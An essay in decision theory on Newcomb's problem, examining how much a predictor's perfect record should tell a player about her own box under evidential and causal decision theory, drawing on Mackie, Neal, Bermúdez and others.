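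If you know nothing special about yourself, your chance of being in this small group is at most about 0.6 percent, so the group hardly matters. But you might have a trait that is rarer than that. Suppose one person in 2,000 has it, and you start with even odds on whether people with the trait are readable. You assume everyone else is readable, and you don't know whether any of the thousand players had the trait. The chance that none of them did is 61 percent.

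A perfect record was certain if people with the trait are readable, and it still had a probability of (1 − 1/4000)¹⁰⁰⁰, or 78 percent, if they are not. So your probability that you are readable rises only from 50 percent to 1/(1 + 0.78), or 56 percent. The predictor's chance of being right about you is 78 percent, far below the 99.9 percent that the rule of succession gives when applied to the whole record.

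EDT still favours taking one box, which is worth about $781,000, compared with $220,000 for taking both. It would favour taking both only if you had started out more than 99.9 percent sure that the trait makes people unreadable. If the large sum were only $10,000, starting out about 92 percent sure would be enough. The rare trait is therefore a serious objection to the claim that the predictor is almost certainly right about you, but usually a weak objection to taking one box under EDT.

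### How the players were chosen

A predictor could also have a perfect record because it plays only with people it can read. Suppose only a tenth of people are readable, and the predictor interviews candidates and turns the others away. Its thousand successes are then very weak evidence about people in general. Whether they apply to you depends on how you came to be playing. If you passed the same interview, your invitation is evidence that you are readable, and you can rely on the record. If you took a sick friend's place without an interview, p is 0.1 and the predictor's hit rate for you is 55 percent. EDT still favours one box at the standard payoffs, but at the lower payoffs the two choices have equal expected value.

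The choice of players can make a record misleading even when the predictor isn't trying to make itself look good. Neal allows the organisers to restrict the game, for example to people between 15 and 75 or to people who have read a book on decision theory. He rules out restrictions that would remove everyone who makes one of the two choices, or everyone inclined to think carefully, because the problem would then be uninteresting. Such restrictions can also make the record weaker evidence about the people left out. If all the players in a record decided in ten seconds, someone who has spent a week on the question has reason to doubt that the record applies to her.

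Someone may also have left failures out of the record. If a predictor guesses by tossing a coin in 2,000 games and publishes only its successes, its list will show about 1,000 predictions, all correct. If you know the failures were left out, the lack of failures on the list is no evidence of the predictor's ability. If you only suspect it, your suspicion limits how strong the evidence can be. Suppose you think there is a 10 percent chance that the compiler would omit failures, whether the predictor is perfect or guessing. A perfect predictor would certainly have a list with no failures, while a guesser would have about a 10 percent chance of one, almost entirely because of omission. The list therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the perfect predictor by about ten, and a longer list would hardly increase this.

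If you first gave the perfect predictor a 1 percent chance, you should now give it about 9 percent. That is far above the 0.1 percent needed at the standard payoffs and just below the 10 percent needed at the lower ones. In such a case, you would learn more from one day of watching games chosen in advance than from another thousand names on the list, because a guesser would have only about a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting ten out of ten forecasts right in front of you.

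You may also have heard about only the most successful of many predictors. If 1,024 people each made ten forecasts by tossing a coin, you should expect one of them to get all ten right. This could easily explain a short perfect record, but not 67 successes, which would take more than 10²⁰ guessers.

### A record of your own

In the model with readable and unreadable people, a few forecasts about you can count for more than a thousand about strangers. A thousand games played by strangers raised the probability that the person with the rare trait is readable from 50 to only 56 percent. Suppose the predictor then correctly forecasts her own choices in five out of five games with the boxes. If she were unreadable, this would happen only one time in 32. Her probability of being readable rises to about 98 percent, and the predictor's expected hit rate with her rises to about 99 percent.

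If the predictor is always right about readable people, a single mistake about her proves that she is unreadable. The predictor's hit rate for her drops to one half, and under EDT she should take both boxes. If the predictor is instead right about readable people 99 percent of the time, which is more realistic, one mistake with no earlier successes in predicting her lowers her probability of being readable from 56 percent to 2.5 percent. The hit rate for her is then about 51 percent, which is still just high enough for EDT to favor one-boxing at the standard payoffs.

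Few versions of the problem provide this kind of record, because each person usually plays only once. Your own record then consists of other choices, as in Nozick's original, and its usefulness depends on how far you expect it to carry over to the choice of boxes. If you were sure that a friend could always predict your ordinary choices, but thought there was only a one in five chance that this extended to Newcomb's problem, p would be 0.2 and your hit rate would be 60 percent.

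Leslie (1991) imagines a player who has his own record with the boxes. He has faced them twenty thousand times, each time deciding at the last moment and often as randomly as he could. The opaque box has always contained one of two messages signed "Professor Laplace". In one, Laplace writes that he predicted the player would open both boxes.

This player can't object that the record is about other people or other choices. He could still say that today is different, perhaps because he has just read an argument that is new to him. Treating today's game as exchangeable with the earlier ones is also a judgement, about occasions instead of people. But if the player has chosen as randomly as he could and Laplace has still been right, Laplace apparently hasn't been relying on the player's usual reasons, so a new reason today gives the player little ground for expecting a mistake.

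## What the record shows about how the predictor works

A predictor's record is evidence of how it works as well as of how often it succeeds. Leslie's player, for example, has learned from his twenty thousand games that Professor Laplace can't simply be a good judge of character. The method matters to the next player because a predictor that relies on people's habits might fail with someone unusual, while one that uses a trapdoor in the opaque box would succeed with anybody. With a trapdoor, what you take would also determine what you get, so CDT would no longer favour taking both boxes.

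### Mackie's survey

In *Newcomb's Paradox and the Direction of Causation*, Mackie (1977) goes through the possible explanations of a perfect record and asks what each would mean for the next player. He calls the predictor "the seer" and reduces the large sum to $10,000, because nearly everyone could make good use of that, whereas a million dollars might be a curse. With his sums, EDT favours one box only if the two hit rates total more than 1.1.

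| How the seer gets it right | What follows for the player |
|---|---|
| A hidden trapdoor removes the money if the player goes for both boxes | Take one box |
| The choice affects the earlier prediction (backward causation) | Take one box |
| The seer learns from the player's choices in earlier rounds | Take one box |
| The seer reads a character that the player could shape beforehand | Become someone who takes one box |
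| The seer reads character, but players can fool him systematically | Seem to be a one-boxer, then take both |
| The seer hypnotises players into doing what he predicted | Two boxes would be better, but the player isn't free to take them |
| The seer's psychology is infallible, and character fixes the choice | Asking what to choose is idle |
| The seer has been lucky, or his hypnosis or psychology can fail | Take both boxes |

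In the first three rows, taking one box helps to cause the payment, now or in a later round, so EDT and CDT agree. The hypnotist needs no skill at prediction, because he decides whether to fill the box and then makes the player's choice match. Against a seer whom players can fool, Mackie advises starting out with the intention of taking only the closed box and changing your mind at the last minute. In a repeated game, you would have to convince the seer every time that you had reformed, and then take both boxes again.

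Mackie concluded that the situation, as people intend it, "simply cannot occur". This is fairly persuasive for a predictor that never fails, since each explanation seems to imply either that the contents of the box depend on the choice or that the choice is no longer open. It is much less persuasive for a predictor that is only usually right. Neal notes that Mackie softened his view for cases where character doesn't rigidly determine the choice. In such cases, the player can still deliberate, the contents of the box are settled, and the forecast can still be a good guide to what she will do.

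Nozick excluded backward causation, but some philosophers have since allowed it. Gallow, in *Newcomb's Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*, a review of a 2018 essay collection, describes how Huw Price and Yang Liu do this. They accept an agency theory of causation, on which one event causes another if it would be rational to bring about the first when the second is all you want. If taking one box is an effective way to get the million, then it causes the earlier prediction, and CDT agrees with EDT. But this theory can't help you tell from a record whether one-boxing causes the prediction, because you would first have to decide that one-boxing is rational. A two-boxer looking at the same thousand games will conclude that it doesn't cause the prediction.

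### Which methods would work on you

Profiling predicts a person's choice from characteristics that went with one choice or the other among earlier people. How well it works on you depends heavily on whether you resemble the people in the record, so that those characteristics go with your choice too. A profiler who knows your education and taste in books might predict most players correctly and still miss someone who changed her mind last week after talking to a friend.

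A cruder predictor could just ask people what they will do. In *Is Omega Impossible?*, an online discussion, one commenter points out that this might well beat chance, because some people are honest, and that the right response is to lie and take both boxes. Another claims to be able to predict from Yudkowsky's public writings that he would take one box. A third proposes testing whether the predictor's model is so like you that it will decide whatever you decide. Old writings fail that test, because you can always go against them. But EDT doesn't require a model that good. If people rarely go against what they have written, and you have no reason to think you will, the writings are strong evidence about your choice.

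A predictor could also simulate your thinking from detailed measurements of your brain, without having met anyone like you. A record of accurate predictions about strangers would show that its measurements and calculations work on human brains, so they should work on yours too, unless your decisions depend on details too fine to measure.

A predictor that cheats after people choose can do so with anyone whose choice it can observe in time, even someone who tosses a coin. But if its record is due to luck, you have no reason to expect its next forecast to be right.

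### Comparing the explanations

Suppose that, before seeing any results, you consider three explanations. You give a probability of 98 percent to profiling that is right about 90 percent of players, 1.9 percent to trickery after the choice, and 0.1 percent to simulation. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that trickery and simulation never fail. By Bayes' theorem, you multiply each prior by the probability of the record under that explanation, and then divide by the total. After n correct forecasts in a row:

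P(profiling) = 0.98 × 0.9ⁿ ÷ (0.98 × 0.9ⁿ + 0.019 + 0.001)

| Correct forecasts in a row | Profiling | Trickery | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 1.9% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 94.5% | 5.3% | 0.3% |
| 37 | 49.8% | 47.7% | 2.5% |
| 67 | 4.0% | 91.2% | 4.8% |
| 1,000 | about 0% | 95% | 5% |

A profiler with a 90 percent hit rate would get a thousand forecasts right in a row with probability 0.9¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻⁴⁶, so you can ignore that explanation. Every success was certain under both trickery and simulation, so the odds remain at their initial 19 to 1 in favor of trickery, and further successes would not change them.

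The record rules out only profilers that make mistakes fairly often. A profiler with a hit rate of 99.9 percent has about a 37 percent chance of getting through a thousand games without an error. If you had assigned 1 of the 98 percentage points to such a profiler, its probability would now be about 16 percent.

A perfect record may count slightly against simulation, since a real simulation would presumably fail occasionally. If a simulation were right 99.9 percent of the time, a perfect record would raise the odds in favour of trickery to about 52 to 1. A single mistake would be evidence that the predictor is honest, unless a trickster makes mistakes on purpose. The person who started the online discussion says that if Omega were right 75 percent of the time, he would suspect a clever con man of pretending to have limits.

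In this example, your uncertainty about the method hardly affects the belief question. Trickery and simulation both make it nearly certain that the contents of the box will match your choice. But it has a large effect on the choice question for a causal decision theorist. Let t be her probability that the predictor will change the contents to match her choice. Taking one box gains her $999,000 if it will, and costs her $1,000 if the contents are already fixed. CDT therefore favours one box when:

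t × $999,000 > (1 − t) × $1,000

This holds whenever t exceeds 0.001. If her prior for trickery is 1.9 percent, she should take one box before seeing any games. With Mackie's $10,000, t must exceed 0.1, and on these priors she would switch from two boxes to one after seventeen straight successes. A long enough record can thus lead a causal decision theorist to take one box without accepting EDT, because she has come to doubt that the box is beyond her influence.

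In the thought experiment, you know that nobody can alter the contents of the boxes after the predictor fills them. With an actual predictor, you would need evidence of this as well as of its accuracy. The person who started the discussion would take one box because he thinks Omega is a con man. He calls 100 correct forecasts out of 100 pathetic evidence to the contrary, because stage magicians have made signed cards turn up in sealed envelopes in front of millions of people. This seems right, although EDT and CDT do not disagree about his reason for taking one box.

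### Telling a trick from a prediction

You could learn more by watching the box. Scientific American (1974) discusses a version in which the far side of the opaque box is transparent and someone has been staring into it for a week before the choice. The observer could report whether the money ever moved. Even an imperfect observer would help. If a trickster could fool the observer only half the time, the probability of ten correct predictions in ten observed games would be 1/1,024 for a trickster and 1 for a simulator. The odds would then go from 19 to 1 for trickery to about 54 to 1 for simulation.

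You could also ask some players to follow a random number that arrives from outside after the predictor has filled the boxes. A simulation has to include the player's surroundings as well as her brain, so Neal requires the rooms to be isolated from the outside world. Neither a simulator nor a profiler could predict a number from outside, so their forecasts about these players should be right only about half the time. A trickster would still get them all right, as would a predictor whose forecasts depended on the future. If the predictor follows Nozick's rule and leaves the box empty for anyone who chooses by chance, all these players should find it empty, unless somebody fills it afterwards.

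You can also find out what information the predictor had about the players. If it never examined their brains, it can't have simulated them. If it had no information about them at all, it can't have profiled them either, which suggests a trick.

### Staged records

Somebody might have faked the record without tampering with any boxes. The players could be actors, or someone could have written the forecasts after seeing the choices. Such a record would look perfect but give you no evidence about your own box. A hidden trapdoor, by contrast, would make your payment depend on your choice, as it did for everyone else.

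If 1 percentage point in the earlier example moves from profiling to a staged record, with a forecast about you that is no better than a coin toss, then after a thousand successes trickery has a probability of 63 percent, staging 33 percent and simulation 3 percent. The predictor's hit rate in your own case is only 83 percent, whichever choice you make. This is still high enough for EDT to favour one box, even with Mackie's sums, but well below the 99.9 percent that the rule of succession gives.

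A staged record can still put someone in a real dilemma. *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, a blog post about Ahmed's book, argues that a player faces Newcomb's problem as long as she believes someone has predicted her choice, even if no one has. To produce that belief, it describes an experiment in which you swallow a pill and then learn that it stops you forming memories for a few minutes. The experimenter shows you a transparent box with $10 in it and an opaque one with $1,000 or nothing, all for your favourite charity. He tells you that you faced the same choice yesterday, after taking the same pill, and that he filled the opaque box only if you took just that box then. You have watched him do this successfully with many other people, and with the same person on many days.

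The other people could be paid actors. The post suggests that many players would still be more than 80 percent confident that the experimenter was telling the truth. Suppose a player is 80 percent confident, thinks yesterday's choice is a sure guide to today's, and expects the box's contents to be unrelated to her choice if the experimenter is lying. Her hit rates then total 1.8, and with these payoffs EDT needs only 1.01. Her belief could be reasonable given what she has seen, even though the record was staged. Learning about the actors would remove most of her reason for it.

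Neal's profiling scenarios also need some deception at the beginning. People's choices may depend on how accurate they think the predictor is, so it has to learn how they would choose if they believed it had a given accuracy. It doesn't have that accuracy yet, so the first people it studies see fraudulent evidence. Later players can see honest evidence, once the predictor has found an accuracy figure that matches how people behave when they believe it. A player who knows this procedure would need some assurance that she isn't in the first group.

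### Neal's simulated player

Neal argues that profiling can never be nearly perfect. Someone's choice might depend on whether she happens to recall a particular memory while thinking, or on whether her pencil breaks during a calculation. The predictor can't learn this from data about earlier people, because her brain differs from theirs in its fine details. To reach an accuracy of, say, 99.99 percent, it would have to simulate her thoughts in detail, along with the room she is in.

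Neal also assumes functionalism, the view that having a mind depends on what goes on in a system and not on what the system is made of. A detailed enough simulation of you would then be conscious, and it would have the same experience as you of sitting in front of two boxes and wondering what to do. So if you know that the predictor works this way, you can't tell whether you are the real player or the simulated one, and Neal gives each possibility a probability of one half.

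If you are real, the boxes are already full or empty, and taking one costs you $1,000. If you are simulated, your choice determines whether the predictor puts the million in the real player's box. Assuming that you care about what the real player gets, the causal advantage of taking one box is:

½ × (−$1,000) + ½ × $1,000,000 = $499,500

CDT therefore recommends one box, and the result doesn't depend on the predictor's accuracy. The gain is only about half the million because two versions of you are making the choice. If both take one box instead of two, the total gain is $999,000. EDT also recommends one box, by a margin of $999,000 × R, where R is the predictor's accuracy as before. This margin depends on R because your choice is also evidence about what the other version of you does.

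This undermines one common argument for EDT. People often find it obvious that they should take one box when the predictor is almost never wrong, and they count this against CDT. If such a predictor must be running a conscious simulation, taking one box is also correct under CDT, so the intuition favours neither theory. Neal accepts that you might deny that this is a Newcomb problem, since a player who may be simulated can't be sure that the boxes are already full or empty. In that case, he says, no Newcomb problem with near-perfect predictions is possible.

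The weak point is his claim that near-perfect accuracy requires simulation. It is convincing for people who could go either way, but many people have settled views about Newcomb's problem, and for them a few questions might be enough. A predictor that played only against philosophers who had published a defence of one answer could do extremely well by reading their work. A perfect record would therefore show that you might be simulated only if you also knew that the players included people who were hard to predict by simpler means.

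### Several simulations

A simulation that isn't exact might include some random variation, and the predictor could run it several times and go with the majority. Neal works out what you should do if you know that it runs three. Suppose that you and all three simulations decide by chance, each taking one box with probability p. At least two of the three simulations take one box with probability q = 3p²(1 − p) + p³, and the real player's expected payoff is:

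$1,000,000 × q + $1,000 × (1 − p)

The expected payoff is highest when p(1 − p) = 1/6,000, which gives p = 0.99983, or taking both boxes about once in 6,000 times. The expected payoff is then $1,000,000.08, eight cents more than from always taking one box. The gain exists because a single simulation that takes both boxes does no harm when the other two take one. With Mackie's sums, the best p is about 0.983, and the gain is $8.43.

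You reach the same answer by reasoning as a player who might be one of the simulations. With three simulations and one real player, you have a 1/4 chance of being real, in which case taking one box costs you $1,000. You have a 3/4 chance of being simulated, in which case your choice matters only if the other two simulations disagree, which has probability 2p(1 − p). The expected loss and gain balance when p(1 − p) = 1/6,000, so you would have no reason to regret either outcome of your random choice.

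Neal cares about the eight cents because some people think the real and simulated players are a single person who must make a single choice. If they were right, randomising separately could not help.

### Doubts about the simulated player

If a simulation of you would be a "zombie", which behaves like you but experiences nothing, then you know that you aren't it. Neal says that he would treat such a simulation like profiling and take both boxes. But you would have to be very sure that the simulation isn't conscious for CDT to recommend this, because CDT favours one box if the probability that you are the simulation is above 1/1,001. If you think there is a 1 percent chance that the simulation is conscious, and so a 0.5 percent chance that you are the simulation, one-boxing has an expected causal advantage of about $4,000. With Mackie's payoffs, you would need to be at least 18 percent confident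 that the simulation is conscious for CDT to favour one box.

Another doubt is whether a simulated player would care about the real one. Her existence will presumably end soon after she decides, and the money will go to somebody else. If you would be indifferent in her position, you should choose as though you were real, and then EDT and CDT disagree as usual. Neal thinks such indifference is hardly coherent, because the person you are changes from minute to minute, and if you cared only about exactly the person you are now, you wouldn't care about your own future either. Someone could reply that the simulated player cares about her future self because it will continue her present life, which the real player won't do. But she needn't care much about the real player. At the standard payoffs, it is enough for her to value the real player's money at a thousandth of her own.

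The blog post's memory-pill experiment avoids both doubts if it runs on two successive days, because both versions of you are flesh and blood and want the money to go to the same charity. Taken literally, the experimenter's speech implies that you heard the same words on the first day, when they were false, so you can't tell which day it is. If it is the first, taking one box puts $1,000 in tomorrow's box. If you think the two days are equally likely, CDT favours taking one box by $490.

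Simulating a person in detail may be impossible. Present technology is nowhere near it, and quantum physics rules out an exact copy. Neal thinks a rougher copy might be possible in principle and quite similar to you, but that for some players the copy would often make a different choice. An artificial intelligence running on an ordinary digital computer would be easy to copy, but he regards that as a separate problem with its own difficulties. He also leaves aside the worry that a predictor able to simulate you might have no real player and no money. In that case neither choice would earn anything, so the comparison between them would depend only on the cases where the money is real.

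### Bermúdez's challenge

Bermúdez asked in the title of a 2018 essay whether Newcomb's problem actually exists. *Against Newcomb* (thiagovscoelho, 2025) lists Bermúdez's conditions for a case to qualify. The payoffs must have the usual order, the state of the box must be causally independent of the choice but probabilistically related to it, and EDT and CDT must give conflicting advice. The player herself must also be able to see the conflict.

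He has no patience with ever more elaborate stories about mysterious beings, and he doubts that anyone can meet his challenge to fully describe such a case and account for the player's probabilities. As Gallow explains his view, a player in a realistic case can learn everything relevant about the prediction before she acts, so she learns nothing new about it from acting.

A perfect record doesn't meet the challenge, because many possible explanations of it violate one of the conditions. If a trickster changes the box's contents afterwards, or if causes can work backwards, the contents depend causally on the choice. If the predictor runs a conscious simulation, EDT and CDT agree. A staged record might produce the right probabilities in someone who doesn't know it was staged. This seems to be a legitimate answer, since Bermúdez requires only that the beliefs be rational, even if they are false.

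thiagovscoelho goes further and argues that nobody could rationally believe herself to be in Newcomb's problem. If you don't already know both the forecast and your choice, he says, you can expect them to match only on the basis of some mechanism that links them. If the mechanism bypasses your deliberation, you have no real choice to make. If your deliberation does make a difference, you can no longer know in advance that the forecast will match.

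The player needs to know less than the argument assumes. Good evidence that some mechanism is at work is enough, and a long record can provide this while leaving several candidates open. Her deliberation can also affect her choice and still be predictable. A chess player's next move depends on her thinking hard about it, but a coach who knows how she thinks may still guess it four times out of five. A record of such guesses would give her good reason to expect the next one to be right, unless she knew something about this game that her coach didn't.

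Neal responds to Bermúdez's challenge by describing a predictor like this coach. It is right much more often than chance but far from always, and it relies on statistics about people in different categories, which it could collect with present-day methods.

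## A full calculation for prediction by category

Neal's predictor sorts people into groups by facts such as education, birthplace and brain volume, and bases each forecast on how other people in the same group have chosen. It never models anyone's reasoning, which makes it simple enough for Neal to calculate what a player should believe about her own box. Neal does this for players who know different amounts about how the predictor works. The predictor might be right about 70 percent of all one-boxers and 70 percent of all two-boxers, but its chances of being right about a particular player if she one-boxes and if she two-boxes could still be quite different from those figures.

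### From groups to forecasts

Three numbers describe each group. Its share, w, is the proportion of the population in the group. Its one-boxing rate, q, is the proportion of its members who would take one box. Its forecast probability, p, is the chance that the predictor forecasts one box for a member. The predictor measures w and q but chooses p. If p is 0.3, it forecasts one box for a random 30 percent of the group.

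A group contributes a fraction qw of the population as one-boxers, and the predictor is right about pqw of them. Adding up over all the groups gives the two hit rates, which Neal requires to equal a single value R:

r1 = Σ pᵢqᵢwᵢ ÷ Σ qᵢwᵢ = R

r2 = Σ (1 − pᵢ)(1 − qᵢ)wᵢ ÷ Σ (1 − qᵢ)wᵢ = R

In his main example there are two groups, with shares of 0.8 and 0.2 and one-boxing rates of 0.05 and 0.55. Out of 1,000 people, this gives:

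| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would take one box | 40 | 110 | 150 |
| Would take two boxes | 760 | 90 | 850 |

The obvious method is to forecast the more common choice in each group, which is two boxes for group 1 and one box for group 2. The predictor is then right about 110 of the 150 one-boxers and 760 of the 850 two-boxers, so r1 is 0.733 and r2 is 0.894. To make the two rates equal, it has to be right about more one-boxers and wrong about more two-boxers. The best way to do this is to still forecast one box for everyone in group 2, and also for a random 13.9 percent of group 1. Both hit rates are then 0.770, the highest equal rate these groups allow.

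Making the hit rates equal lowers the predictor's overall accuracy from 87 to 77 percent, below the 85 percent it would get by predicting two boxes for everybody. It also lowers the sum of the hit rates from 1.63 to 1.54, so there is no reason to equalize them if the predictor is only meant to tell one-boxers from two-boxers.

A predictor can also be equally accurate for one-boxers and two-boxers in the whole population but very unequally accurate for them within a group. In another of Neal's examples, a tenth of people belong to a group in which 40 percent take one box, and everyone outside it takes two. The highest hit rate the predictor can achieve equally for one-boxers and two-boxers is 94.1 percent, which requires forecasting one box for 94.1 percent of the group, even though most of its members take both. A two-boxer in this group therefore finds the million 94 percent of the time.

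Prediction by category works only if groups differ in how often they take one box. Neal thinks it would be a remarkable coincidence if they didn't, since groups differ on average in almost everything. The survey of philosophers gives some support. The totals from PhilPapers, combined with the figures for decision theorists in *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, show that about 22 percent of the decision theorists who picked a side favoured one box, compared with 46 percent of the other philosophers. On these figures, a predictor that knew only whether a philosopher was a decision theorist could have equal hit rates of about 0.514, which is weak but above the threshold of 0.5005. These are survey answers, though, and people might choose differently if a million dollars were really at stake.

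Narrower groups should allow better forecasts, but they need more data. Twenty yes-or-no attributes define more than a million groups, and the predictor would have to observe hundreds of millions of people to count the one-boxers in each. Neal suggests a statistical model in which the attributes and the choice interact only in pairs, which has 231 parameters instead of about two million. The predictor could use the model to sort people into bands, such as those with an estimated 10 to 20 percent chance of taking one box, then use new people to measure the actual one-boxing rate in each band. If the model is poor, the bands will be less useful, but the measured rates will still be right.

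The predictor also has to find an accuracy figure that stays true once people believe it, and Neal admits there might not be a useful one. People who hear that the accuracy is 0.7 might behave in a way that lets the predictor reach only 0.65, people who hear 0.65 might allow only 0.6, and so on down to 0.5. He doubts this would happen. People who trust the predictor less will probably take two boxes more often, but he sees little reason for them to become harder to predict.

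### Neal's independence condition

Suppose the predictor has managed all this and is right at rate R for each choice. Neal's condition for a genuine Newcomb problem is that your own-case hit rates are also R, or very close to it. Writing B for everything you know, including R and whatever you have learned about the method:

P(forecast is right | you take one box, and B) = P(forecast is right | you take two boxes, and B) = R

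If the condition fails, EDT still favours one box as long as your two hit rates total more than 1 + K/M.

The condition holds exactly if you don't know which group you belong to. You may even know every group's w, q and p, provided that your only evidence about your own group is the size of the shares. In the example with 1,000 people, 110 of the 150 one-boxers are in group 2. So if you take one box, you should be 73.3 percent confident that you belong to group 2, where a forecast of one box is certain, and 26.7 percent confident that you belong to group 1, where its probability is 0.139:

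Your hit rate for one-boxing = 0.733 × 1 + 0.267 × 0.139 = 0.770

If you take both boxes, you are in group 1 with probability 0.894, and the predictor forecasts two boxes for that group with probability 0.861. Group 2 adds nothing because the predictor never forecasts two boxes for its members. The probability that the predictor forecasts two boxes for you is therefore 0.894 × 0.861, which is again 0.770. One-boxing is worth about $770,000 and two-boxing about $231,000.

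Within a group, the choice and the forecast are independent, because the predictor doesn't distinguish one member from another. Your choice is evidence about the forecast only because it is evidence about which group you are in.

This calculation gives R for any values of w, q and p that produce equal hit rates of R in the population, so it still gives R if you don't know those values. Neal accepts that you would almost certainly know your group if the predictor used age, height or place of birth, but you might well not know it if the predictor used brain volume or gene variants.

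### Knowing how the predictor treats your group

Suppose you know your group and its forecast probability p. The chance that the million is in the box is p, whatever you do. The predictor's hit rate with you is p if you take one box and 1 − p if you take both. These add up to 1, so even under EDT, taking both boxes is better. In group 1 of the example, one-boxing is worth about $139,000 and two-boxing $140,000. In group 2 the million is certain, so one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,001,000.

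The same thing can happen if you choose at random and know the odds. Suppose half the population take one box with probability 0.8, the other half take one box with probability 0.2, and the predictor can tell the two halves apart perfectly. If it forecasts each person's likelier choice, it is right about 80 percent of one-boxers and 80 percent of two-boxers. But once you have settled on a 0.8 chance of one-boxing, you can work out that it has forecast one box for you. Its hit rate for you is therefore 1 if you take one box and 0 if you take two. Before the random draw, your probability that the forecast is right is still 0.8, and Neal considers a weaker condition that requires only this. But EDT requires the two separate rates, which total 1.

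A player may also be able to work out the forecast from what the predictor asked. In *The philosopher’s paradox*, Viger, Hoefer and Viger (2019) describe a game show whose oracle, Cassandra, interviews the contestants beforehand and is right 99 percent of the time. A single working parent of three takes one box and wins the million. The next contestant is a graduate student in philosophy, whose classmates scoff at the parent for leaving $1,000 behind. The student tells the host that Cassandra asked her only whether she was a graduate student in philosophy. She reasons that she can't change what is in the box, so she takes both boxes and leaves with $1,000, glad that she didn't go home with nothing.

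Viger and colleagues side with the parent. They argue that a rational person's states of mind fit together over time, so her earlier character shapes both Cassandra's forecast and her own later choice. They compare this to a golf swing. The follow-through can't affect a ball that has already left the club, but a golfer who doesn't mean to follow through will hit the ball badly.

Neal thinks the student is right in the story as told. She knows that Cassandra had only one fact to go on, and she can tell from her classmates' scorn what philosophy students nearly always do. She can therefore infer, before she chooses, that the box is empty. Cassandra's hit rate for her is close to 0 if she one-boxes and close to 1 if she two-boxes, so she and an evidential decision theorist should agree on taking both boxes.

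This seems correct, and it fits with what Viger and colleagues say about a similar case. They accept that if a contestant fell ill and a friend took her place without an interview, the friend should take both boxes, because her choice would have no connection with the forecast. The student is in much the same position. Cassandra would have made the same forecast for anyone who gave the same answer, so she used nothing that distinguishes this student from her classmates. Viger and colleagues also assume that Cassandra responds to signs of each player's final choice, even if the player changes her mind several times after the interview. To do that, Cassandra would have had to notice more than a one-word answer, such as how the student gave it.

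The inference also depends on philosophy students being nearly unanimous. In the PhilPapers survey, only about 56 percent of the philosophers who picked a side were two-boxers. A predictor aiming for equal hit rates might predict one-boxing for many of them, so a player who knew only that she was a philosopher could not tell whether her box was empty.

Neal tries to repair the story by making the student a newcomer who has just left a career in military intelligence and has never heard what her classmates think about the boxes. If she regards herself as a typical philosophy student, her own choice gives her evidence about what the others would do, and so about Cassandra's forecast. But if she thinks her old career makes her unusual, the condition fails again, because Cassandra could be right about 99 percent of philosophy students without being any good at predicting former intelligence officers.

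### Knowing your group but not how its members choose

The repaired story is an example of a more general case where you know your group but not its one-boxing rate or its forecast probability. Neal calculates your own-case hit rates by starting from a prior over the one-boxing rates. In the simplest version, every rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely in each group. You know the shares and that R is 0.7.

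You first discard every combination of rates with which the predictor couldn't achieve 0.7, which removes the cases where the groups are too alike. You then treat your own choice as a sample of one from your group. If you took one box, you weight each remaining combination in proportion to your group's q, and if you took two, in proportion to 1 − q. With two groups, each combination of rates determines the p the predictor must be using, so you can average p over the weighted combinations to get your probability that the million is there. With three or more groups, different sets of forecast probabilities can produce the same R, and Neal spreads your belief evenly over them.

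Your choice can therefore be quite strong evidence about the forecast, even though you are only one person. You know that the predictor is fairly accurate, so the groups must choose quite differently from each other, and your choice helps show which option your group tends to pick.

| Shares of the two groups | Hit rate if you are in group 1 | Hit rate if you are in group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.700 | 0.700 |
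| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.727 | 0.660 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.717 | 0.631 |
| 0.95 and 0.05 | 0.704 | 0.620 |

Each figure is the hit rate for both choices. When the groups are the same size, the condition holds exactly. When they aren't, members of the smaller group should expect the predictor to do worse with them, because errors with a smaller group lower its overall results less. Weighting 0.717 and 0.631 by the shares of 0.8 and 0.2 gives 0.700 again.

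Neal proves some general results that explain these figures. Claim A covers groups that you know are equal in size. If you regard the groups as exchangeable, meaning that swapping their names would not change your opinions about their one-boxing rates, then both your hit rates equal R. Nothing distinguishes one group from another, so learning which one you belong to is useless, and you are in the same position as someone who doesn't know her group. The proof requires slightly less than exchangeability.

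In Claim C, you don't know the shares either, and you have no reason to think any particular group is larger than another. Both hit rates again equal R. For example, you might know that the shares are 0.6 and 0.4 but not which is which. The larger group contains 60 percent of people, so you should be 60 percent confident that you are in it. Your hit rate is then 0.6 × 0.727 + 0.4 × 0.660, or 0.700. Without knowing the sizes of the groups, you can't tell whether you are in the group that the predictor predicts less accurately.

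Claim B is weaker. It allows any known shares and assumes that you treat the two choices alike, meaning that you think any set of one-boxing rates is exactly as likely as the same set of two-boxing rates. Your two hit rates are then equal, but they need not equal R.

Your hit rates can even fall below one half. Suppose you belong to a group with a fifth of the population, and two cases are equally likely. Either 5 percent of the larger group and 45 percent of yours take one box, or 95 percent of the larger group and 55 percent of yours do. The best equal hit rate is about 0.74 in both cases. To reach it, the predictor must forecast the minority choice for your whole group, which means one box in the first case and two boxes in the second. If you take one box, the first case becomes 45 percent likely, and only in that case is the predictor right about you, so your hit rate for one-boxing is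 0.45. The rate for two-boxing is the same, so the two total only 0.9. EDT values one-boxing at $450,000 and two-boxing at $551,000, although the predictor is right about 74 percent of each kind of player.

That example requires unusually definite beliefs, but Neal's tables include less extreme cases. In the most lopsided of these, the groups' shares are 0.8 and 0.2, you are in the smaller group, and you initially expect about 28 percent of the larger group and 40 percent of yours to take one box. Your hit rate is 0.769 if you take one box and 0.287 if you take two. You think the predictor has probably forecast one box for people like you whatever you do, so you would expect to find the million 71 percent of the time even if you took both boxes.

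The hit rates in this case total 1.056. At the standard payoffs, EDT still favours one box, by $769,000 to $714,000. If the large sum is only $10,000, EDT favours one box only when the total exceeds 1.1, so here it favours both boxes, by $8,130 to $7,690. The total is low largely because the groups differ in size. With the same opinions and groups of equal size, the rates for your group would be 0.722 and 0.538, which total 1.26.

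### Adding private knowledge

So far, the predictor has used everything relevant that you know. Neal next divides people by a private trait as well, such as having read Nozick's essay or having developed a headache while deliberating. The predictor's one-boxing rate for a group now averages over members with and without the trait, while your choice is a sample only from the members who match you on it.

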